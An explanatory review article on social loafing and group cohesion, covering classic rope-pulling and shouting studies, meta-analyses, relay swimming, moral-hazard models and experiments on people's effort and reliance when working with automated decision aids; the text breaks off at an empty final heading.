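# Social loafing and group cohesion in teams that use automated decision support

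## What are social loafing and group cohesion, and when is a machine part of the team?

Social loafing is the tendency of people to put less effort into a task when they do it collectively than when they do it individually. Psychologists have studied it under that name since the 1970s, using tasks such as pulling ropes, shouting and judging pieces of writing. Textbooks recommend group cohesion, the forces that hold a group together, as a remedy. Both ideas come from research on all-human groups. Many groups now work with software that reads scans, flags suspicious payments or proposes diagnoses before anyone on the staff has decided. People may put in less effort when they work with such a system, as they do with one another, and group cohesion may or may not prevent this.

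Social loafing is the drop in effort that occurs when people working alongside others have their output pooled rather than kept separate. In collective work, individual contributions go into one common product. In coactive work, people do the same task side by side, but each person's product stays separate. Four clerks who each check their own stack of invoices are working coactively. If they draw from one pile and the office keeps a single count of their errors, they are working collectively. Coactive work is a better baseline for measuring loafing than solitary work, because the presence of other people can itself change how hard someone tries.

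### Lost effort and poor coordination

A group can also fall short of the sum of its members because they get in each other's way. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, observed this in the 1880s when he measured how well men could push or pull a load. Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, repeat his figures from a 1927 German summary. Men pulling a rope alone averaged 63 kg of force. Three together managed 160 kg, compared with 189 kg at perfect efficiency, and eight managed 248 kg, less than half of what they could have pulled separately. Psychologists knew the work only through that summary for decades, until Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, went back to the original article. Comparing groups with individuals had been a side interest for Ringelmann, who knew that motivation might play a part but attributed the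 shortfall to poor coordination.

Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, separated the two causes. They first repeated the rope pulling with 102 male students. Then they tested 36 more men one at a time, each with five confederates who posed as fellow participants. All six wore blindfolds, on the pretext that the study concerned visual feedback. The real participant stood first in line, and the confederates behind him did not pull, though one swayed the rope slightly and there was some grunting. None of the men suspected the deception. Because nobody else was pulling, poor coordination could not explain a weaker pull, yet the men pulled at about 85% of their solo strength when they believed that two others were helping. The figure was about the same when they believed that five were helping.

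Latane and colleagues credit Levinger himself with pointing out a weakness in the design. Confederates who were not pretending to pull stood and watched, so a man who pulled alone had five onlookers, while a man in a supposed group of six had none. The audience may have made the men pull harder when alone, without any slackening in the groups.

In a shouting experiment by Latane and colleagues, six men at a time sat in a soundproofed room wearing blindfolds and headphones. A constant 90-decibel recording of people shouting kept them from hearing themselves or anyone else. Before each trial, a voice announced who would shout. The experimenters could switch one man's headphones to a different track, so that he expected others to shout with him while the other five heard that he would shout alone. Psychologists call such an imaginary group a pseudogroup. The audience was the same on every trial,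 but the men still shouted less loudly when they believed that others were shouting too.

Output per person, as a percentage of what people produced alone:

| Experiment | 2 people | 3 people | 6 people | 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringelmann, rope, real groups | 93 | 85 | – | 49 |
| Ingham and colleagues, rope, real groups | 91 | 82 | 78 | – |
| Ingham and colleagues, rope, pseudogroups | 90 | 85 | 86 | – |
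| Latane and colleagues, shouting, real groups | 66 | – | 36 | – |
| Latane and colleagues, shouting, pseudogroups | 82 | – | 74 | – |

The gap between 100 percent and a pseudogroup's percentage is lost effort, since nothing else can lower output there. Latane and colleagues concluded that loafing caused about half of the shortfall in shouting. Their percentages fit this well for pairs, where loafing accounts for 18 of the 34 points lost, and a little less well for groups of six, where it accounts for 26 of 64. The rest of the shortfall came from voices that were out of step or aimed in different directions, and from sound waves that cancelled each other. In rope pulling, lost effort seems to account for a larger share of the shortfall, about 14 of 22 points in groups of six, though that figure comes from comparing two studies with slightly different procedures.

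Both teams suspected similar causes. One was low identifiability, meaning that when the meter shows a single reading for the whole group, an observer cannot identify or evaluate one person's contribution. Another was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member feels less responsible for an outcome because others share it. Neither cause is specific to physical effort. Latane and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who evaluated poems and editorials reported less mental effort when they were among several unidentifiable judges than when they were the only judge. That task is much closer to checking a computer's recommendations than physical work is.

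### Losses on average, or losses and gains?

Karau and Williams (1993), in *Social Loafing*, combined 78 studies and found that people working collectively put in less effort than people working individually, by about 0.44 standard deviations on average. If effort follows a bell curve, roughly two in three people working individually try harder than the average person working collectively. The loss was smaller when someone could evaluate individual contributions, when the task meant something to the participants, and in Eastern cultures compared with Western ones. People who expected a co-worker to perform poorly tended not to loaf, and some worked harder than they did alone, which psychologists call social compensation. Karau and Williams brought these findings together in their Collective Effort Model, which holds that people's effort in a group depends on how much they expect it to lead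 to outcomes they value.

Teamwork had no overall effect on effort in a preregistered meta-analysis of 622 effect sizes and 320,632 participants (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021, *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*). The meta-analysis combined research on loafing with a separate line of research on cases in which people try harder in groups than alone. Researchers had long seen loafing as the normal result of group work, but their studies came mostly from laboratories, where students who had never met did brief tasks of no consequence.

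That result does not cancel the earlier one, because the average combined real losses with real gains and depended on which designs researchers happened to choose. Dispensability, the belief that one's own effort makes little difference to the group's result, best separated the losses from the gains. People tried less hard than they did alone when their contribution was dispensable, and harder when it was indispensable. Chances to compare themselves with teammates could also raise or lower their effort. A moderately stronger teammate is motivating, according to a summary by the researchers' university, TU Dortmund (2021). People also tried less hard when their individual work was not evaluated, but evaluation was not enough to make them try harder than they did alone. An employer who starts to measure individual output can therefore hope to stop the loafing but should not count on much more.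 Task meaningfulness, one of the stronger influences in 1993, made no detectable difference in the newer analysis.

Torka and colleagues also compared what people did with what they reported. Participants who had worked harder in a team said so, but those who had slackened did not report it. Studies that only ask staff how hard they work beside a colleague or a computer will therefore tend to miss loafing.

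The largest body of field evidence comes from swimming, where relay swimmers also race individually over the same distance, so their performances in the two settings can be compared. Neugart and Richiardi (2011), in *Sequential Teamwork in Competitive Environments*, analysed more than 300,000 performances and found that swimmers did worse in relays, especially in the early positions. They interpreted this as free riding, or cutting one's effort because the group will get the result anyway. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues (2017), in *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, reanalysed 302,576 of these swims, taking into account what was at stake. When a team had a realistic chance of a worthwhile result, and that result was worth as much as success in an individual race, effort rose steadily from the first swimmer to the last. The first swimmer still did worse than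 in individual races, but the other three did better. When those conditions were not met, swimmers in all four positions did worse than in individual races.

The apparent gain in relays may come from the flying start, since the second, third and fourth swimmers can time their dive to a teammate's arrival and so look faster than they are. Skorski, Etxebarria and Thompson (2016), in *Breaking the Myth That Relay Swimming Is Faster Than Individual Swimming*, added 0.73 seconds to these swimmers' times to correct for this and concluded that the advantage disappears. Hüffmeier and Krumm (2018), in *No Myth far and wide*, rejected that conclusion. Two smaller pieces of evidence favour a real gain. *How relay swimmers achieve performance gains*, a pilot study that timed separate sections of the race, found that swimmers covered the sections slightly faster in the relay (5.65 seconds on average,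 against 5.68), with quicker strokes. *Predicting performance in 4 x 200-m freestyle swimming relay events*, which corrected for the start, found that the slowest member of a team typically swam 0.62 seconds faster than in the individual event. It also found that relay position generally did not matter, so the evidence that gains rise steadily from first swimmer to last is weaker than the evidence for a gain. The gains in the 2017 analysis also depended on the stakes, whereas a flying start helps a swimmer whether or not a medal is in reach.

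Offices are harder to study. In *Effort Gains in Occupational Teams*, Hertel, Nohe and colleagues (2018) asked 137 employees from an online panel and 70 people at software companies to relive specific episodes from recent working days, three alone and three in a team, and to rate their effort in each. People reported more effort in team episodes where they felt indispensable than when they worked alone, but self-reports of this kind pick up gains and miss losses. Hertel and colleagues also describe a call-centre study that used performance records. Workers did better on a project team than alone during the six weeks when the office posted everyone's figures, but worse in the team than alone before the posting began and after it stopped.

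Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues (2022) review their field studies and hypothetical scenarios in *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains* and argue that social psychology has been too pessimistic about groups. On this evidence they have a point, although the gains occur often rather than always. Effort in a group depends on how the work is arranged, and ordinary arrangements can lower it, as they did in the call centre.

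### Group cohesion

In the open textbook chapter *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, Schimmel and Daniel define cohesion as how connected and committed people feel to the group. This definition combines two things that researchers usually separate: task cohesion, which is commitment to the shared work, and social cohesion, which is liking among the members. A surgical team may have strong task cohesion without socializing, while old friends on a dull committee may have only social cohesion. The distinction matters for loafing because friends can forgive each other's slackness as easily as they can shame each other out of it. Schimmel and Daniel list cohesion among the things that counteract loafing, and Latane and colleagues had already noted the popular belief that cohesion makes individuals try harder.

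### When the other member is a machine

An automated decision aid, such as software that circles a suspicious spot on an X-ray, gives a person a detection, diagnosis or recommendation before the person decides. An AI teammate is an AI system that an organisation or experimenter presents to people as a member of the group and not only as a tool. The difference lies partly in how the system is presented, so the same program can be an aid in one hospital and a teammate in another.

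For social loafing, the structure of the work matters more than whether the machine is called a teammate. A machine acts as a co-worker when it does some of the same task as a person and their outputs are combined into one result. An accountant's calculator does not qualify, because the accountant does not also do the calculations by hand. A program that searches the same X-rays as a radiologist does qualify, because a tumour found by either counts as found, which makes the radiologist's own search more dispensable. Whether people also see the machine as a member of the group probably affects cohesion more than it affects how much a person's effort matters to the result.

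A person who works alone with a machine can loaf only by leaving work to the machine. When several people share a machine, as when two pilots monitor one autopilot, they can also loaf on each other. Organisations often choose this arrangement for human redundancy, assigning two or more people to check the same thing so that one catches what another misses. But each pilot may leave the checking to the other, even if neither regards the autopilot as a teammate.

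People who put in less effort when working with a machine are not necessarily loafing. Suppose a program catches 99 of every 100 faulty welds and an inspector working alone catches 90. An inspector who only glances at the welds the program has passed, and uses the time saved to check those it could not classify, has a good reason to try less hard at one part of the job. Researchers call it misuse when people rely on automation where they should not, and disuse when they fail to rely on it where they should. Both terms describe whether the reliance was appropriate, not the motive for it. Automation bias, which means using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, comes closer to describing a motive. But a person can take that shortcut out of misplaced trust, without thinking of the work as shared. Attention also lapses when people work alone. Those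 who watch a screen for rare signals tend to miss more of them as time passes, even when they know that nobody else will catch what they miss.

The classic experiments avoided this difficulty because a man pulling on a rope learns nothing from the men behind him, so relying on their information cannot explain why he pulls less hard. A decision aid both shares the work and supplies information about the right answer, and either could make a person look less carefully. To show that people loaf when they work with a machine, an experimenter would have to let them believe that it is sharing the job, withhold its answers, and measure how carefully they look, much as Ingham and colleagues did with their blindfolds.

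## Why would a person try less hard when a machine shares the task?

In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka proposed three reasons why people rely too heavily on automated aids. People may be saving mental effort, deferring to the authority of a machine they believe is more reliable than they are, or trying less hard because responsibility has diffused. Any of these could explain why an inspector merely glances at a weld the computer has passed, but only the third would make it social loafing.

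*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, combines the three reasons in one scheme. Psychologists had traced lost productivity in brainstorming groups to cognitive, social and motivational processes. Other researchers already described a person and a computer as a team with one nonhuman member, so Dzindolet and colleagues supposed that the same processes would operate in such teams. The framework covers disuse of automation as well as misuse.

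The cognitive process is automation bias, in which people lean on a machine's answer as a shortcut. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a study in which many pilots who received a poor route plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka said in an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). This process does not require a machine, or even a shared task. Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to lean on a human adviser's answer in the same way. The bias cannot operate if the answer arrives only after the person has decided.

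In the social process, people compare how reliable they expect the aid to be with how reliable they expect to be themselves, and they rely on the aid if they expect it to be more reliable. Both estimates can be wrong. People tend to overrate their own ability, but they also expect a great deal of machines. Students about to search photographs for a hidden soldier predicted that an automated aid would make about 14 errors in 200 and a human helper about 46. People may also be slow to revise the comparison. In an experiment by Lee and Moray, people running a simulated orange juice plant rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session, even after a failure.

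### From dispensability to effort

Dzindolet and colleagues based their account of the motivational process on the psychologist James Shepperd's theory of social loafing, in which effort depends on expectancy, instrumentality and outcome value.

Expectancy here means the extent to which members feel that the group needs their efforts to succeed. Feeling dispensable lowers it. A person who thinks the aid is better at the job will feel dispensable and should try less hard, as people do when they work with a more capable colleague. A difficult task raises expectancy. In an experiment by Harkins and Petty, people in groups of nine listed fewer uses for a knife than people working alone, but the difference disappeared when the object was a detached doorknob, which is harder to find uses for.

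Instrumentality is how strongly members feel that the group's success will lead to a good outcome. Shepperd told some students that seven of ten groups would earn a reward. He told others that the members of the best four groups out of 40 would enter a lottery with one winner, giving each student about a 1 in 200 chance. The students offered the lottery performed worse, even though they guessed their chance of winning at about one in four. Dzindolet and colleagues apply this to a battlefield with many soldier-and-computer teams, where a soldier who expects the other teams to decide the outcome has little reason to try.

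Outcome value is the importance of the outcome minus the burden of working for it. Workload adds to the burden because attention given to one task is taken from the others. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who only monitored an automated system did not over-rely on it, but people who also had two manual tasks did. Fatigue and boredom should add to the burden too. So should the trouble of switching between manual and automatic control, but this tends to keep people in whichever mode they started with, so it can produce disuse as easily as misuse. Rewards and penalties make the outcome more important. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that in combat, where an error can kill, misuse may disappear and disuse may become the problem. They mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems.

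The evidence for expectancy and instrumentality came from all-human groups, and the studies with real automation mainly concern workload. Even the workload result has another possible explanation, since a person with three tasks who leaves one to a machine may be dividing limited attention sensibly. Dzindolet and colleagues also treat effort and reliance as opposites, assuming that a motivated operator does the job by hand, but such an operator might equally well work out when the aid tends to fail and rely on it the rest of the time.

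### The Collective Effort Model

Karau and Williams's Collective Effort Model comes from the same family of theories but divides the path from effort to reward into more steps, which Shepperd and Taylor set out in *Social Loafing and Expectancy-Value Theory*. An inspector whose team earns a bonus for a low fault rate, for example, has to believe that looking harder will find more faults, that finding more faults will improve the team's result, that a better result will earn the bonus, and that some of the bonus will reach the inspector. The inspector also has to want the money more than the ease of not looking. Motivation is the product of these beliefs and the value of the reward, so if any one of them is zero, motivation is zero. Motivation can fail in more ways in pooled work because a person working alone depends on fewer steps.

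Dzindolet and colleagues put dispensability under expectancy. Shepperd and Taylor limit expectancy to the link between a person's effort and that person's own performance, and they put dispensability in the next link, between individual and group performance. Shepperd and Taylor's scheme is more useful for work with a machine because it separates these two links. A radiologist may be sure that a longer look would find more tumours and equally sure that the software would have found them anyway. Training in how to look would strengthen the first belief without changing the second.

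Shepperd and Taylor tested the links separately. In their first experiment, 103 students in small groups thought of uses for household objects, and some learned that the top tenth of 40 groups would win pizza or cinema tickets. After each of four practice rounds, the experimenters gave these students false feedback. Some read that their group was close to the winning threshold, between the 82nd and 92nd percentiles, while others read over the rounds that it had fallen from the 86th percentile to the 49th. The students wrote their ideas on slips of paper and put them in a common box. Some believed that nobody could count their individual ideas, but the experimenters could, because the slips differed slightly in size between cubicles. Students worked hard when they thought that their own performance would affect the group's. In a second experiment, students also worked hard when they thought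 that the group's performance would affect its reward.

An older experiment by Kerr and Bruun, which Shepperd and Taylor describe, comes closer to the situation of someone paired with a machine. People worked in pairs at blowing air, each believing they were either the stronger or the weaker partner. The weaker partners tried less hard when the better score counted for the pair, and the stronger partners did so when the worse score counted. A person and a program that search the same scans work under something like the first rule, so the person should try less hard when the program seems better. The Collective Effort Model also allows for social compensation, in which the person tries harder because the program seems poor. The comparison is imperfect because a weaker searcher can still find tumours that a stronger one misses, whereas a weaker blower could add nothing to the pair's score under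 that rule.

### Does a person's contribution stay identifiable?

Low identifiability is one of the oldest explanations of loafing, but Dzindolet and colleagues left it out of their motivational process. They argued that individual contributions tend to be identifiable and evaluated when a person works with a computer. This is clearly right in one sense, because software can log every button press with a time and a name, and the operator's actions are easy to tell apart from the machine's.

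*Automation*, a final report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students, one at a time, flew a simplified flight simulator. They had to track a target, report passing waypoints and respond when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an automated monitor that announced these events. The students knew that the monitor was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate. The monitor did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18.

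These students did not stay alert even though they could be identified, since the computer recorded every response and no other person was there to share the blame. Too much trust in the monitor is not a convincing explanation, because the students who used it estimated that it announced only about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

Overall, students with the monitor responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68. A supervisor who judged each person by total score would have concluded that the aided students were more attentive. Their lapses showed only when the monitor failed, because the rest of the time students who waited for its announcement pressed the same button as students who watched the gauges.

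Identifiability covers both who did the work and how carefully they did it. When a machine supplies answers, a record can show who did the work without showing how much care they took. A radiologist's signature under a scan that the software has cleared shows who signed it, but almost nothing about how carefully they read it. Only the cases that the software gets wrong distinguish a careful reader from a careless one, and those become rarer as the software improves. When the software is very good, one person's effort may be about as hard to see as one man's pull on a rope with seven others.

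Skitka's students reported equal effort whether or not they had the monitor, which fits the finding of Torka and colleagues that people who slacken in groups do not report it. But the three questions asked whether they had tried to improve their tracking and respond faster, and a student who had stopped looking at the gauges between announcements could truthfully answer yes. The questionnaire also asked whether the monitor had allowed them to "off-load responsibility", so Skitka did consider diffusion of responsibility a possible cause. The experiment cannot separate it from automation bias, because the monitor's silence also wrongly indicated that there was nothing to respond to.

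### Hidden effort and shared rewards

Economists studied the same problem through pay. They call it moral hazard when effort is a burden to the person making it and others cannot observe that effort. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) asked what happens when people produce something together and only their total output is visible.

Effort is efficient when each member works until the value that a little more effort would add to the team's output equals the value of what the member would give up. Suppose two partners split their profits equally, and an extra hour of work from either would earn the firm $100 but take away leisure that the partner values at $60. The hour is worth working, but the partner would receive only $50 for it and so does not work it. For both partners to make the efficient choice, the firm would have to pay each of them the full value of whatever they add.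 It cannot, because the shares of an extra dollar must add up to a dollar.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) fills in the proof that no rule for sharing pay, fixed split or otherwise, solves this if the team divides exactly what it earns. When output falls a dollar short, nobody can tell who slackened, so each person's pay has to fall by about a dollar to deter them all. In a team of five, total pay would have to fall by about five dollars when only one dollar is missing.

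The solution is to let the team's total pay differ from the value of its output. Each member receives a fixed sum if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short, and someone outside the team keeps what is left over. Holmstrom saw this as a reason why firms whose owners are partly separate from the workers have an advantage over partnerships. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that shareholders are useful even if they don't monitor anyone's work, because they can claim what is left over.

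*Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) models teams in which an AI system can replace a worker, and assumes that the system, unlike the workers, always exerts effort. The machine also takes no share of the profits. A self-employed inspector who buys a scanner therefore still keeps the full value of every extra fault found, and Holmstrom's problem does not arise between inspector and scanner. It does arise between an inspector and an employer who bears most of the losses, with or without the scanner, and among several inspectors who share one scanner and one bonus.

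The machine changes how much a person's effort matters. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer who wants to pick the best of several projects. An AI system identifies it with probability E, and a person can identify it with a probability that depends on effort. If the system has the final say, the person's research matters only when the system has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E, so effort falls as the system improves. Athey and colleagues call this "falling asleep at the wheel". People try harder when they have the final say, provided that they and the employer favour different projects, because if they do no research they are left with a recommendation they like less.

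In the simplest numerical version, the person's effort equals 1 − E when the system decides, where E is how often the system works. If the employer values the person's choice and the system's equally, the employer receives E + (1 − E)² of the best possible payoff. That is 100% with no AI, 75% with a system that works half the time, and only 91% with one that works nine times in ten. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may want to limit an AI system's reliability, leave the decision to the person, or even adopt a system with a bias that the person dislikes. The losses are this large partly because a person working without AI never fails in this version. The figures also leave out the burden of effort on the person, which matters a good deal.

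### When trying less hard is efficient

An illustration with invented numbers can separate a sensible reduction in effort from loafing. An aid catches a share a of the faults in a batch of welds. An inspector catches a share e of the rest, at an effort cost of ce²/2, so that each further gain in thoroughness costs more than the last. Every fault that both miss costs L, and the inspector bears a share s of that loss, whether through pay, blame or conscience. For each fault in the batch, the inspector faces a personal cost of

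s(1 − a)(1 − e)L + ce²/2

which is lowest when

e = s(1 − a)L/c.

In the table, L is 0.9 and c is 1. Total cost is the loss from missed faults, whoever bears it, plus the inspector's effort.

| Aid | Inspector's share of the loss | Effort (e) | Faults caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.90 | 90% | 0.495 |
| None | Half | 0.45 | 45% | 0.596 |
| Catches 80% | All | 0.18 | 83.6% | 0.164 |
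| Catches 80% | Half | 0.09 | 81.8% | 0.168 |

When an inspector who bears the whole loss from missed faults gets an aid, effort drops from 0.90 to 0.18, and the two together catch fewer faults than the inspector caught alone. Total cost still falls by two-thirds, though an auditor who saw only the drops in effort and detection would probably suspect slacking. Getting back to 90% detection would require an effort of 0.50 and raise total cost to 0.215, because the extra searching would cost more than the faults it prevented.

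If the inspector bears only half the loss, effort halves again, to 0.09, and total cost rises to 0.168. Only this last drop is loafing, which means putting less effort into the same task. The aid itself changed the task, because the same search now turns up a fifth as many faults as it did before. The right comparison is therefore with an inspector who has the same aid and bears the whole loss.

In this example, loafing adds only 0.004 to total cost with the aid, against 0.101 without it. The increase with the aid is this small only if each missed fault causes a modest loss. If that loss were five times as large, halving the inspector's share would add 0.101 even with the aid. Organisations that keep a person beside a very reliable machine usually do so because a rare miss would cause a large loss, so this example may not be typical.

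The example also explains the employer's reluctance in the model by Athey and colleagues. Someone who counts only missed faults would turn down this aid and any other that caught less than 89% of faults. The worst aid would be one that caught about 44%, because the inspector and the aid together would then find only 72%. Someone who also counts the inspector's effort would accept any aid, because total cost falls steadily as the aid improves. Which view is right depends on who else suffers from a missed fault. If L leaves out the harm to people under the bridge when the weld fails, the inspector's reduced effort only looks efficient.

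The same caution applies to the word overreliance. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a person may rationally accept an AI system's advice while knowing that their own judgement is better. Suppose someone would be right 90% of the time after careful thought, and the system is right 85% of the time. If a correct answer earns $5, a wrong one loses $5, and thinking takes effort they value at $1, then thinking adds only 50 cents to the expected payoff, which is less than the effort is worth. *When Thinking Pays Off* treats this as a misalignment. That is correct if the organisation has more at stake than the $10 difference between a right and a wrong answer for the person, but otherwise the person has made a good decision.

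Employers who have more at stake can try to buy the missing effort, but this gets harder as the machine gets better. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this difficulty the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose an employer pays a reward for each correct result. If the machine's error rate falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, a checker has a tenth as many chances to earn the reward by checking, so the reward has to be ten times as large to produce the same effort. The employer also pays it for all the results that would have been correct without checking. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that under any payment rule based only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows without limit as errors disappear. They propose planting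 errors and rewarding people for catching them. However, the proof assumes the goal is a fixed level of effort, and in the welding example the efficient level falls as the aid improves. An employer needs to keep raising the reward only if each miss does more harm as misses become rarer, or if the original effort was worth keeping for some other reason, such as practice for when the machine fails.

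All of these models assume that people weigh costs and probabilities correctly, though Mosier and Skitka's first two reasons suggest that they may not. The models still help us work out what would count as evidence of loafing. An inspector who bore half the loss before the aid arrived and still bears half afterwards was already holding back, so the machine is not the cause. For the machine to cause loafing, its arrival has to lower that share, s, for instance because the inspector feels that the software would now be blamed for a missed fault.

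Measuring effort alone cannot show whether an inspector is loafing or trusts the aid too much. If the aid catches 80% of faults, an inspector who knows this and bears half the loss would choose an effort of 0.09. An inspector who bears the whole loss but wrongly believes that the aid catches 90% would choose the same effort. An experimenter therefore has to find out what people believed about the aid as well as measure their effort.

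## Does effort fall when one person works with an automated partner?

Few experiments have measured how hard people work with a machine. Most researchers record whether people catch the machine's mistakes and infer effort from that. People miss more when a machine has already done the job, which suggests less effort, but researchers who timed people or tracked where they searched have usually found that they worked about as much as they did without the machine.

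### Gift bags and circuit boards

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes the experiment closest to the rope-pulling studies, which was run by Onnasch and Panayotidis. Participants packed cotton balls of specified colours and numbers into gift bags. They did this once alone, while a robot packed its own bags, and once with a human or robot partner who filled the same collection box. Like the men on the rope, the robot gave them no information about the right answer. Onnasch and Panayotidis found no drop in the number of bags participants filled in six minutes with a partner, and no increase in mistakes. People who worked with the robot reported the least effort, but this was only a trend. Onnasch and Panayotidis suspected that their measures were too crude or that participants hardly noticed they were in a team.

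Cymek and colleagues chose a task that was easier to skimp on. They asked students to search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Each picture was blurry except inside a small square that followed the mouse, so the computer could record how much of a board a student uncovered and how long the search took. The researchers analysed data from 42 students, after excluding one who worked with electronics and one who misunderstood the task.

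One group, the coactive baseline, worked alone while an industrial robot arm called Panda supposedly inspected a different set of boards. The other group received boards that Panda had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects, and had to find any it had missed. Panda could not inspect anything, but the students had watched it move from board to board with a webcam in its gripper, and none voiced any doubt. The marks covered every defect on the first 240 boards. On the last 80, five of the 24 defects had no mark, which put Panda's overall detection rate at 94.8%.

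Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of the five critical defects, compared with 3.3 for those who worked with Panda. But both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of the boards and sped up with practice, from about 19 seconds per board at the start to 11 by the end. In a questionnaire, both groups said they had tried hard, done a good job and felt responsible for the task.

The evidence for that gap is thin. The reported p-value of .029 seems to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. The finding of equal effort is also uncertain, because a sample this small can reliably detect only large differences between groups. The statistical tests of area and time also left out the last 80 boards, where the missed defects were, although the averages for all four blocks make a large difference in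 either unlikely.

### Lost motivation or lost attention?

Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who worked with Panda kept moving the square across each board but thought less about what it uncovered. Similarly, in an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, people working with an automated assistant called up the information they needed to detect its error but still missed the error. Afterwards they had no idea what the information had been. In a study of airline pilots by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, most pilots scanned the display showing the automation's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

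If concentration counts as effort, these students put in less of it, and Cymek and colleagues treat this as a possible form of social loafing. Another explanation is that unmarked defects were rare. Students who worked alone had 24 defects to find in every 80 boards, whereas those who worked with Panda went through 240 boards with none left to find. People tend to miss rare signals even when they work alone.

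A third group could have tested this by working without a robot on boards that contained only the five critical defects. If they had missed as many as Panda's partners did, the rarity of the defects would be enough to explain the misses. If they had missed fewer, the robot would have made a difference, though perhaps only because its 240 faultless boards had led the students to trust it. The questionnaire had no question about how reliable the students thought Panda was.

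The time they spent is also evidence against a simple loss of motivation. A student who wanted an easy session could have uncovered half of each board and left early, but Panda's partners did neither. However, as Cymek and colleagues point out, people in a laboratory usually assume that someone is recording what they do. A student who wanted to slack without being caught would keep the mouse moving and let their mind wander, which would produce the same results. It is therefore safer to say that the students lost attention, and the experiment does not show whether lost motivation was the cause.

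### Seeing the machine's answer first

The hidden-soldier experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues are often cited as evidence that people rely too heavily on machines. Students saw photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, for about three-quarters of a second each. About half the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. In the first experiment, a "contrast detector" indicated whether a soldier was present before the student answered. According to *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students viewed 226 slides, either without a detector or with one that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time.

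Students with an aid had an error rate of .27 when the aid was wrong and .13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues called the first kind of error misuse and the second disuse, and concluded that misuse was more common however reliable the aid was.

The two figures show that the verdict influenced the students, but not that they relied on it too much. If a student would be wrong on 20% of slides without help, and the aid lowered or raised that rate by seven percentage points, the result would be exactly these rates. Some of the errors counted as misuse are ones the student would have made without the aid. The figures could even come from people who relied on the aid too little. With an aid that was right 90% of the time, error rates of .13 and .27 would give about 14 errors per 100 slides, while a student who always copied the aid would make 10. This calculation is rough because the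 published rates are averages over all three aids and come from a signal-detection analysis instead of a plain count of wrong answers.

In later experiments, students gave their own answer and rated their confidence before they saw the aid's answer. After 200 slides, some learned how many errors they and the aid had made. The students then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the aid's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Among those who had learned that the aid made far fewer errors than they did, 81% still chose their own decisions. When students justified their choice in writing, nearly a quarter said they trusted the aid less than themselves. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

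Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to the order of presentation. A verdict that arrives first can settle a doubtful case before the student has formed a view, whereas a student who has already answered has a view to defend. This is plausible, but the two sets of experiments differed in more than order. The first measured many separate answers, which an aid can influence slightly, and the second measured a single choice between the student's whole record and the aid's. A student might take advice on difficult slides but refuse to let the aid decide all of them. Dzindolet and colleagues call the comparison indirect evidence.

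Neither version measured effort. The slides disappeared too quickly for anyone to search longer, and a student who looked as hard as possible could still sensibly follow the aid because the picture had been unclear. Choosing whose answers would count took the same work either way. People can also reject a machine's advice out of laziness, by sticking with a first guess instead of reconsidering it. Reliance and effort are therefore different things, although asking people to answer first prevents them from saving effort by waiting for the machine's answer.

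### What happened to the attention that the monitor saved?

In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, students with an automated monitor missed far more of the six events it failed to announce than students without one. They also tracked their target no better than the students who had to watch the gauges unaided, so if they paid less attention to the gauges, there was no measurable benefit to their other task. This is some of the best evidence that students with automation reduced their effort rather than redirected it, although the tracking task may simply have been hard to improve at.

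The monitor also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. On average, students followed 3.92 of them, and 23% followed all six, though every student with the monitor recalled afterwards that the gauges were always accurate. They may not have looked at the gauges and map, or may have looked without taking in what they saw, as Panda's partners seem to have done. Without eye-tracking data, we can't tell which.

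Skitka looked for causes by correlating the errors with the questionnaire answers. Students who agreed more strongly that the monitor let them off-load responsibility missed more of the unannounced events (r = .44) and followed more wrong instructions (r = .66). This fits diffusion of responsibility. But students who believed that the monitor made their responses more accurate also made more errors of both kinds (r = .44 and .59), which fits an explanation based on trust about equally well. The students answered after the task, so those who had waited for announcements may have been describing what they did rather than why.

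Two further correlations favour trust as the explanation. The more often students thought the monitor had given a wrong instruction, the fewer errors they made. In the text, Skitka interprets this the other way round, as showing that students who thought the monitor most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations as she labels them are negative. Although the students underrated the monitor on average, those who trusted it more seem to have checked it less.

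### Recruiters with better and worse AI

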